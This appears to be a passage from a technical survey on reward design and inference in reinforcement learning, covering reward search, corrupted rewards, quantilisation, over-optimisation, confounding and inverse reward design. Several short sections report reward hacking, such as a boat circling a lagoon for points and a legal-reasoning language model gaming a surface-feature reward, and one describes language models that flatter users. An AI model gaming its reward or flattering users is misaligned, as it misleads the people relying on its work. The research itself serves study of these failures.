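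*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a design much like the critic and actor. A small language model proposes formulas for the reward, other language models train on them, and the proposer learns from their validation scores. The formulas can express R_O, which is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the best version completed 76.4 percent of tasks of kinds absent from its training, compared with 29.7 percent for a model trained on R_O.

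That version's search was 80 runs of 10 epochs, or passes through the training tasks, followed by a final run of 100 epochs. R_O's agent trained for 150 epochs, so the search and final run together used about six times as much training. A designer could have trained R_O's agent six times and kept the best result, but it would typically be less than 3 points above the average, because results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Longer training or a larger model might have helped more, but Cheng and colleagues did not test either with as much computation as the full search used.

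In mathematics, where R_O already worked well, the gain was much smaller. On one set of problems, the same version raised accuracy from 59.1 to 60.9 percent. Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of proposing rewards on school mathematics problems, using 56 training runs for each. Final accuracy was 79.2 percent with the trained proposer, 77.2 percent with GPT-4o and 76.5 percent with random proposals. R_O reached 75.8 percent with a single run. The trained proposer did just as well with 28 runs as with 56, so at least half of its runs were unnecessary.

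Two papers from autumn 2026 also limit the search. *Beyond Scripted Search* gives an AI agent a fixed number of samples, and each candidate reward the agent trains uses one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods on simulated robot tasks. Later rounds of each search brought diminishing returns. Five of the methods got 40 training runs per search. The sixth, CARD, trains one candidate per round instead of eight. It used about a tenth as many training steps, and its scores were only modestly lower.

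The same paper gives some support to the original objection. The researchers chose a basic learning algorithm for two of the four groups of tasks because a stronger one solves several of those tasks with almost any reasonable reward. For such tasks, a designer might gain more from a better learner than from a better reward. The paper does not test this trade-off, and it lists computational efficiency among the topics it leaves out.

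More training on R_O is least likely to be a good alternative to a search when the agent almost never earns objective reward. Suppose an untrained robot has a one in a billion chance of completing its task on each attempt, and a training run contains a million attempts. One run has about a 0.1 percent chance of producing any success, and 40 runs have about a 4 percent chance. If a 40-run search finds a reward that guides the robot to the goal, the search is clearly the better use of the budget.

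## Can the search correct an objective reward that is wrong?

Suppose that the objective reward R_O, which scores the agent, differs from what the designer wants. U(R) is then only a measured return, and each candidate also has a true return, U_true(R), that the designer can't see. The basic proof still works, but only for the measured return:

U(R*) ≥ U(R_O)

It puts no limit on how low U_true(R*) can be. Take a set of three candidates:

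| Internal reward | Measured return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| R_O | 4 | 4 |
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 1 |

The search picks B. The measured return more than doubles, but the true return falls from 4 to 1.

The agent's limits may protect the designer from a flaw in the objective. The search for a better internal reward makes up for those limits, so it can expose the flaw. In the boat race, a weak learner rewarded with points might never find the lagoon where it can collect them endlessly, so it races. A better internal reward could help it explore, find the lagoon and stay there.

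If the designer knows that every candidate's measured return is within ε of its true return, then:

U_true(R*) ≥ U(R*) − ε ≥ U(R_O) − ε ≥ U_true(R_O) − 2ε

This helps only when ε is small. In the table, B's error is 8, so the bound allows a loss of 16. Everitt and colleagues decided against assuming small errors because the assumption fails in all their examples. One is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot observes the highest possible reward while doing nothing useful.

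### A model of corrupted reward

Everitt and colleagues describe such problems with three functions. The true reward R_true(s) is a number between 0 and 1 for each state s. A corruption function C_s turns it into the reward that the agent observes there:

R_obs(s) = C_s(R_true(s))

C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works. The agent's *regret* is how much less total true reward it earns than it could have if it had known the environment from the start.

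Their "no free lunch" theorem covers the case where the agent knows nothing about the corruption. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and let the class of environments 𝓜 include every true reward function and every corruption function on those values. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t, the worst-case regret satisfies:

Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max_{π′} Reg(𝓜, π′, s₀, t)

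So the best possible policy can at most halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror, the true reward of each state is 1 − R_true(s), and the corruption function is C_s(1 − x), which cancels the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the first environment, it earns t − G in the mirror. Let H and L be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first environment. The highest total in the mirror is t − L, so the two regrets add up to:

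(H − G) + [(t − L) − (t − G)] = H − L

At least one of them is therefore at least (H − L)/2. The gap H − L is also the regret of the worst policy in the first environment, and applying the argument to the environment where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

The theorem allows a policy to depend on everything the agent has observed, so it also covers an agent that tests different internal rewards and keeps the one with the highest observed return. For the robot, the shower's reward may be false and the reward for baking cakes genuine, or the other way round. Testing more internal rewards gives the robot more data of the same kind, which both explanations fit equally well.

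Treating the reward as evidence instead of as a goal does not solve the problem either. Everitt and colleagues analysed an agent that starts with beliefs about possible corruption and maximises the true reward it expects. They assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even under these assumptions, they constructed environments in which the agent's average regret approaches 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent settles on the state that looks best and cannot find out that this state is corrupt.

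### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. If a robot's sensor is faulty in the shower, the robot has no other source of information about the reward there. The problem becomes solvable if the robot can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen.

Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states give false information, and that the remaining states give correct information about every state they provide any information on. The agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

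- the agent can observe its reward from a state known to be safe;
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. With one corrupt state, reports from three states are enough. If the reports about the shower are 0 from the kitchen, 0 from the hall and 1 from the shower, its true reward is 0. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero over time.

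This assumption suits errors that depend on where the agent is, such as a broken sensor, but not a supervisor who wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, since the robot would hear the same mistake in every room. Watching what people do also isn't enough if their actions near a state are the only evidence about it and the robot misperceives actions there, because the robot has no independent report to check what it sees against.

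### Picking at random from the good options

When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can reduce the damage by optimising less. One way to do this is *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, in which the agent chooses at random among the options that score above some threshold instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the simplest version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

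Suppose that one state in 1,000 is corrupt. Their formula sets the threshold at:

δ = 1 − √(1/1,000) ≈ 0.968

If high rewards are common enough, at least a share 1 − δ of the states reach the threshold, which here means about 32 states. At worst, one of them is corrupt and has a true reward of 0, so the agent avoids it with probability about 0.968. Its average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that always took the highest observed reward might earn no true reward.

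Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

| Agent | True reward per step, 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax choices | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
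| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in every case, so the problem couldn't be detected from its observed reward. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents earned close to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the expected reward from choosing uniformly at random among the five attractive tiles. Their results varied a lot between runs because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays on it. With one goal tile they did much worse, especially at δ = 0.8, the value that the formula gives for one corrupt state in 25. High rewards are rare on this grid, so the theorem's assumption doesn't hold.

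A designer could apply the same idea to internal rewards and choose at random among the candidates with a high measured return. If 20 candidates pass the threshold and only one exploits a flaw, the chance of choosing it is 5 percent. But if 19 of the 20 send the boat to the same lagoon, choosing at random hardly helps. Everitt and colleagues point out the same problem with policies, so their general method samples among policies that earn their reward in different states. They describe this method as unsuitable for practical use.

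### How true return falls as optimisation increases

An error in the objective does no harm if it doesn't change which behaviour scores best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a measured reward that is always too high by the same constant. This reward still ranks outputs correctly, so picking the highest-scoring output from more and more samples can't systematically lower the true reward. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of other errors, under which the true reward can rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

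Errors do harm when the search can find behaviour that the error favours. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the measured reward as a weighted sum of true quality q and a spurious quality s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

If α is 0.8, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.72, while one with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores 0.76. A search choosing between them picks the worse answer, even though the true part has four times the weight of the spurious part.

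The spurious part can also account for all of the improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model for legal reasoning with a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the measured reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the measured reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

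*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that credit a useful step as if it were part of the goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1,000, but the agent then needs 100,000 steps to reach it again. An agent that pursues the goal earns about 0.01 per step. If the measured reward also gives 50 for each step spent at an intermediate stage, an agent that stays there forever appears to earn 5,000 times as much, but its true return is zero. A bonus for capturing a queen in chess is a reward of this type. A search that scored agents by their wins would expose the mistake if the bonus were only an internal reward, but not if the designer had included the bonus in the score.

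How far a designer can safely optimise depends partly on how much the designer knows about the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this for language models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Developers often train a reward model on M choices between two answers, each made by a person, and then optimise the language model against it. K measures how far the language model's answers move from their original distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had found that the true reward first grows in proportion to √K, then levels off or falls.

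Aouad and colleagues treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a share p of all answers relevant. They prove that the expected gain in true reward is at most:

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. However the model uses them, the gain can't exceed that from picking the best of those 2pM. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 3.3σ. A hundred times as much data raises it only to about 4.5σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM), since a larger K risks exploiting the reward model's errors with no prospect of further gain.

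In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward, and they trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its judgements. For each one, they measured the highest true gain from picking the best of up to 8,192 answers. Without noise in the judgements, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest model, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, so the data don't settle the exact shape there. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the true reward, so a designer who saw only the measured reward would not know where the peak was.

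### When the result could be a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a wrong objective leads a very capable agent to do worse than an agent that knows nothing. One baseline is an uninformed policy, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies still, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal and might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold, V†, between the values of these two baselines.

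Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a measured reward must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

Here v is the average value of pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest of these probabilities across all outcomes. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach most safe outcomes, so the reward must identify many of them.

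With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the requirement is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. They suggest that fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem doesn't determine.

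The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. A second version allows outcomes in the same group to share a reward but keeps the groups independent. Human preferences are much more regular than either version assumes, which could greatly reduce the information needed. Both versions also require the designer to finalise the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent to then maximise it exactly.

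*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reaches a less alarming conclusion from a similar starting point. It proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the measured reward can make pursuing that reward catastrophic. But the proof uses a reward that is wrong only in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome, which the paper notes is not a natural mistake. The paper suggests that the most natural approximations are likely to be well aligned if they meet a strong accuracy condition.

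Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then for any amount of information about the true reward, however small, there is a measured reward and a level of optimisation that together beat the uninformed baseline. The method keeps the agent's policy close to the uninformed ones. The theorem doesn't specify which level is right, but it gives another reason why a search that overcomes an agent's limits can be harmful when the objective is wrong. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to update the objective as people see what the agent does, but leave open when this would be enough.

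### A hidden common cause

Statistical confounding, as in the hospital whose records omitted how ill the patients were, can also mislead the search.

Suppose a shop takes 100 dollars on a sunny day and 40 on a rainy day, whether or not its pavement sign is out. Half of the days are sunny. The staff put the sign out on 90 percent of sunny days and 10 percent of rainy ones, and the records omit the weather. Average sales are then:

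with the sign: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94

without the sign: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46

The records show a difference of 48 dollars, but the sign has no effect. If putting the sign out costs 5 dollars in staff time, a search that scores internal rewards from these records will estimate a return of 89 dollars for a reward that makes a robot put the sign out every day, and 46 dollars for one that makes it leave the sign inside. The robot would actually earn 65 dollars with the first reward and 70 dollars with the second.

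The shop could decide by coin toss whether to put the sign out. The weather would then no longer affect the choice, and average sales with and without the sign would both approach 70. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proves a theorem about this difference between watching and acting. In the theorem, a hidden cause C affects both an action X and an outcome Y, and X has no effect on Y. If a learner's models allow X to affect Y, a reward that depends only on X and Y gives the learner no signal to rule that effect out. A learner that also records what happens when it sets X itself can rule the effect out, given enough trials.

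The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that the learner sets X independently of its usual causes, as the coin toss does. The second, *faithfulness*, excludes cases where separate causal influences cancel exactly and hide each other. In a simulation of 500 episodes that met these conditions, the learner that used only outcomes ended with a belief of 0.99 in the false effect and a total regret of 349.22. The learner that used interventions ended with a belief of 0.01 and a total regret of 8.82. The simulation mainly compares two kinds of data, since a trial-and-error learner whose choices don't depend on C is already intervening.

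### Correcting the records without new trials

A hospital can't always toss a coin to choose a treatment. Another option is to use a proxy for the hidden cause. Suppose the shop's records include a thermometer that reads "warm" on 80 percent of sunny days and 20 percent of rainy ones. On days with the sign out, it reads "warm" 74 percent of the time. If x is the share of those days that were sunny:

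0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.74

This gives x = 0.9. Similar equations for sales on warm and cool days give average sales of 100 in sun and 40 in rain. The same calculation for days without the sign gives the same averages, so the sign's apparent effect disappears. This works because the thermometer reads "warm" at different rates in sun and rain. If the rates were equal, the equations would have no unique solution.

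*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* does this over several time steps without knowing the proxy's error rates. It uses the previous and current observations as two proxies for the full state, which consists of the observed state and a hidden context. It proves that this method recovers the expected reward under a new policy if an extra observation carries information about the initial state and certain matrices of probabilities linking the observations to the full state are invertible. The hidden context must also persist between time steps. If the hidden context were the weather, and each day's weather were independent of the last, yesterday's observations would carry no information about today's weather and the method would fail.

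The invertibility condition requires as many possible observations as full states, because only a square matrix can have an inverse. The paper's simulated intensive-care ward has four observed levels of health and two hidden levels of risk, which make eight full states. The required matrix therefore has eight rows and four columns, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the simulation. The return in the simulation was also only about 1.4 percent higher than that of a model that ignored the confounding.

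When the records can't identify the reward, they may still limit it. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, calculate the highest value that each state could have, given the records and a known maximum reward per step. For the share of cases in which the recorded person took an action, they use what happened. For the rest, they assume the best possible outcome. If the shop can never take more than 100 dollars a day, the limits on average sales are:

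with the sign: 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 100 = 97

without the sign: 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 100 = 73

Both limits are valid because the true average is 70 either way, but they still rank the sign first, so a designer couldn't rely on them to choose the action.

Li and colleagues therefore use the limits only to guide an agent that then learns in the real environment, by turning the values of states into a potential-based shaping reward. In one example, a robot learns to walk from records of demonstrators who could sense something it can't. The true value of a stable posture is 5.5 and that of an unstable one is 5.0. From a skilled demonstrator's records, standard methods estimate both values at 10. From a clumsy demonstrator's records, they estimate −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so shaping with these values would penalise the robot for becoming stable. The limits that Li and colleagues calculate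 from both sets of records are 9.5 for stable and 9.0 for unstable. Both are too high, but the difference between them is the correct 0.5 in favour of stability.

The experiments used grid worlds with lava and a wind that the learning agent couldn't observe. One demonstrator took a risky route only when the air was still. Shaping based directly on the demonstration records drew the agent toward that route and slowed its learning. Shaping based on the limits helped it find the safe route, but gave no advantage over the other shaping methods in a world without lava. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* later extended the method to continuous movements, where it outperformed both unshaped rewards and shaping that ignored hidden causes.

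Both methods assume that the agent receives the right objective reward when it acts. If that reward is also wrong, the shaping preserves the policy that is optimal under the wrong reward.

### Leaving bad behaviour out of the set

Measured scores alone are not enough to identify which high scores are false, so any correction needs other information. That information could come from cases where the reward is known to be right, a second observation of the same event, a limit on how common errors are, or the freedom to act and observe the results. A designer who knows how people tend to write rewards can also treat R_O as evidence of what its author wanted.

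A designer can sometimes recognise bad behaviour without being able to score good behaviour correctly. The designer of the boat race knows that a boat that never finishes has lost, however many points it has. In the opening example, removing B from the candidate set would lead the search to choose A, which has a true return of 5.

For a stronger agent, the designer might have to remove R_O as well. Suppose this agent finds the lagoon when it is rewarded with points, so R_O also has a measured return of 9 and a true return of 1. If R_O stays in the set, the winner must have a measured return of at least 9, so A can't win. Keeping R_O in the set, which protects a designer whose objective is right, would then prevent the correction.

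Removing a reward does not always remove the behaviour, because a limited agent may reach the lagoon while pursuing some other reward. It is safer to reject any candidate whose boat fails to finish in trial runs, or to block the lagoon, but both rules depend on the designer being right about what is bad. In the mirror-image environments of Everitt and colleagues, a designer would be right to exclude a behaviour in one environment and wrong to exclude it in the other.

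A few trustworthy judgements of the true return can also help. Suppose a person can reliably judge the races run by R_O's agent and by the agents of the five candidates with the highest measured returns. If the designer chooses the reward whose agent is judged best, the basic guarantee holds again for the true return, because R_O is one of the six options. For example, if the agents of all five candidates circle the lagoon and R_O's agent does not, the designer keeps R_O.

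## What can be inferred if the true reward is among the candidates?

A designer who can't measure the true return may still be able to infer the true reward from evidence, such as what people write, choose or do. Reward inference treats each candidate as a hypothesis about what the designer wants, whereas until now each was a goal that the agent might pursue. The designer has no trusted score for comparing the hypotheses, only evidence that fits some better than others. The set therefore needs to contain the true reward, and including R_O doesn't help if R_O is wrong.

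### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that must reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that optimizes her reward as written will cross lava if that is the shortest way.

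Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied limited agents, whereas the limited party here is Alice. Her reward works in the training environment she had in mind, M, but may fail elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in M, as judged by the true reward:

P(R_O | R_true, M) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in M of a robot given R_O)

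The number β describes how reliable Alice is. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and with a large β she nearly always writes the best one for M. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a probability for each candidate:

P(R_true | R_O, M) ∝ P(R_O | R_true, M) × P(R_true)

Suppose that β = 1 and that Alice could have written only two rewards. One penalises grass and makes the robot take a long dirt path in training. The other ignores grass and makes the robot cut across the lawn. Three candidates for the true reward start out equally likely, and Alice writes the reward that penalises grass.

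| What Alice minds | True return, dirt path | True return, lawn | Chance that she penalises grass | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Grass and lava | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Alice's choice is evidence against the third candidate, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two, which give the same reward to everything the robot can do in a world without lava. The missing lava penalty is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

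In realistic problems the calculation takes a lot of computing, because the likelihood compares R_O with every other reward Alice could have written, and each of those requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the calculation either by sampling a limited number of alternative rewards or by treating the robot's behaviour in training as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

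### A cautious planner

The robot still has to decide what to do with these probabilities. Suppose it now meets lava. The direct route has a true return of 8 if Alice doesn't mind lava and −2 if she does, while a detour has a return of 3 either way. The direct route averages about 3.7, so a planner that maximises the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the plan with the best worst case among a sample of likely candidates:

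best plan = argmax over plans of (lowest return of the plan under any sampled candidate)

The worst cases are −2 for the direct route and 3 for the detour, so this robot goes around.

A worst-case planner needs a common zero point for the candidates. Adding 100 to every return under the "grass and lava" candidate doesn't change how it ranks the routes, but the direct route is then worth 98 under that candidate and still 8 under the others. Its worst case becomes 8, while the detour's is still 3, so the robot crosses the lava. Measuring every return against some reference fixes this. In an initial comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when the reference was the robot's typical behaviour in training.

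The experiments used random grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of the cells in the test maps were lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Robots that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously avoided lava much more often than robots that took the written reward literally. When the sensors conflicted, the cautious robots headed for the target that both sensors recognised.

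A harder version had no indicator for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers that depended on its terrain, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robots still largely avoided the lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three familiar terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

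Caution has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to do better by asking the designer than by avoiding everything unfamiliar.

### Three requirements

For the inference to find the true reward, three things have to hold:

- The true reward has a prior probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there.
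- The evidence separates the true reward from any rival that would lead to worse behaviour where the agent will work.
- The model of how people produce the evidence is right. For Alice, this is the assumption that she writes rewards that work well in training.

These can fail separately. Suppose again that there is a boat race, with one candidate that rewards points and another that rewards finishing. On every training track the targets lie along the course, so both candidates give the same return to any way of driving. If each starts with a probability of 0.5, each still has 0.5 after a thousand demonstrations. On a new track with a lagoon full of targets, the best policy is to circle under the first candidate and to race under the second. The true reward is in the set and the model of the driver may be perfect, but the demonstrations can't show which candidate is true.

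Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless while the environment stays the same. For example, suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely states. One candidate assigns a reward of 1 to each state, while another assigns 2 to the first and 0 to the second. The expected reward is 1 under both, so the difference doesn't affect an exact planner. But if the first state becomes 90 percent likely in a new environment, the expected rewards are 1 and 1.8, and the best action may depend on which candidate is used.

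### Asking and testing

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking assistant whose training flights include a cheap nonstop one that Alice likes. Her written reward correctly picks that flight, but it doesn't show whether she dislikes flying at night. The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would book a night flight for $6 and one that would book a day flight for $8. If the flights are otherwise alike and she chooses the second reward, avoiding a night flight is worth at least $2 to her.

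The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer | candidate)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two candidates are equally likely and predict opposite answers with certainty, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If Alice would answer at random under either candidate, her answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

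Small questions have an advantage because they cover behaviour that Alice would never choose first. Picking the best of five rewards has only five possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 orderings. In tests with simulated people, Mindermann and colleagues found that as few as five randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions in new environments than repeated use of the original method. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further. But the answers depended on behaviour in the training environment, so the system still couldn't learn about features missing from that environment, such as lava.

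A designer can also change the environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies how to choose the environments in which to watch an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. The method first tries each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal the most about what is still uncertain. Once every environment has been tried, the loss from planning with the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

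For an environment outside the available set, their bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in that environment but in none of the available ones. Only adding a suitable environment to the set can remove it.

With 100 random mazes to choose from, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that cycled through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where the expert's random wandering showed that all the reachable cells were equally rewarding. In a separate test on 1,000 unseen environments, the worst loss after 100 demonstrations was 0.126 with this version, 0.196 with cycling and 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one environment.

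Outside knowledge can also help identify the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a condition, due to van der Laan and colleagues, that identifies it exactly: the observer must know of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, knowing that doing nothing always earns zero fixes a reference point in each state, which removes the ambiguity caused by shaping.

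When no more evidence is available, the agent can plan for what remains uncertain. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend the option whose greatest possible loss is smallest across the feasible set, which contains the rewards that fit all the evidence. On the track with the lagoon, suppose that racing earns 1 if the true reward is for finishing and 0.6 if it is for points, while circling earns 0 and 1 respectively. Compared with the best option, racing can lose at most 0.4 and circling can lose 1, so an agent that must pick one of the two should race.

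The 0.4 also measures how little the evidence helps with this decision. A designer who can't accept a loss of that size needs more evidence. Each loss compares two returns under the same candidate, so adding a constant to a candidate doesn't change the loss. This planner therefore avoids the cautious robot's zero-point problem. However, the guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set.

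### When the true reward is missing

An agent whose candidates are all wrong may still become confident. Suppose a traveller takes the cheaper of two flights 60 percent of the time. One candidate predicts 80 percent and another predicts 30 percent. If the traveller takes the cheaper flight 60 times in 100, the odds between the candidates change by a factor of

(0.8/0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.2/0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 6,200

in favour of the first. An agent that began with even odds is now more than 99.9 percent sure of a wrong reward, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other.

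In one experiment by Mindermann and colleagues, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the system considered only weighted sums of single features. It became nearly certain of its answer and then made poor decisions in new environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned of the same problem. If a robot saw terrain as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what its designer wants.

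The designer can sometimes notice that the true reward is missing by checking the winner's predictions. The winning candidate for the traveller predicted about 80 cheap flights in 100, and the observed 60 is five standard deviations below that. But a set of candidates without the true reward can also fit well. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) inferred players' payoffs from their choices in simulated games after removing one of the five features that determined the payoffs. As the data grew, the estimates approached the best possible with four features, and the predicted behaviour moved closer to the real behaviour. A good fit like this gives the designer little warning that the predictions could fail in a new game where the fifth feature matters more.

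An agent's own actions can also keep it from discovering the error. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, define an agent's set of models as misspecified if, for some action, every model in the set differs from the truth about the consequences. With enough data, such an agent's beliefs settle on the models θ that minimise

Σ_a π(a) D(Q(a) ‖ Q_θ(a))

Here Q(a) is the true distribution of consequences after action a, Q_θ(a) is the distribution the model predicts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The weight π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, so errors about actions it never takes don't affect its beliefs. Xu and colleagues apply this to language models that flatter their users. A model that can't represent the difference between approval and accuracy treats the approval it gets for agreeing with users as evidence of accuracy, so it continues to agree.

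Adding candidates helps only if one of them is close to the truth. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether any utility function describes the person. If none does, no set of reward functions, however large, contains the true reward. An approximate reward function might still be good enough for a narrow task such as booking flights.

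### A wrong model of the person

Even if the true reward is among the candidates, the agent can misread the evidence. Suppose someone takes the bus because there are no trains that day. An observer who thinks trains were running may conclude that the person dislikes trains.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors of this kind are harmless. Let f be the assumed model, which predicts a policy for each reward, and let g be how people really behave. They treat some rewards as equivalent, for instance because they rank all policies in the same order. Provided that f itself never confuses rewards that aren't equivalent, it tolerates the error exactly when

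g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

for some function t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, people must behave as the model predicts for a reward equivalent to their own.

A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose actions by the softmax rule, with β in place of τ and each action scored by the best return available after it. If the observer assumes β = 1 but the person's β is 2, the observer infers a reward twice as large as the true one. Doubling the reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the error is harmless.

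An error in the discount factor is more serious. Suppose people discount with 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98. The observer might infer a reward that includes the term 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is shaping under the assumed discount factor and doesn't affect the predicted behaviour. For a planner that discounts with 0.99, the same term equals

[0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is harmless shaping, but the rest is a real reward. If Φ is −1,000 in the lava, the planner gets 10 for entering it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the inferred reward can be very far from the true one, no matter how close the two discount factors are. They prove the same for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

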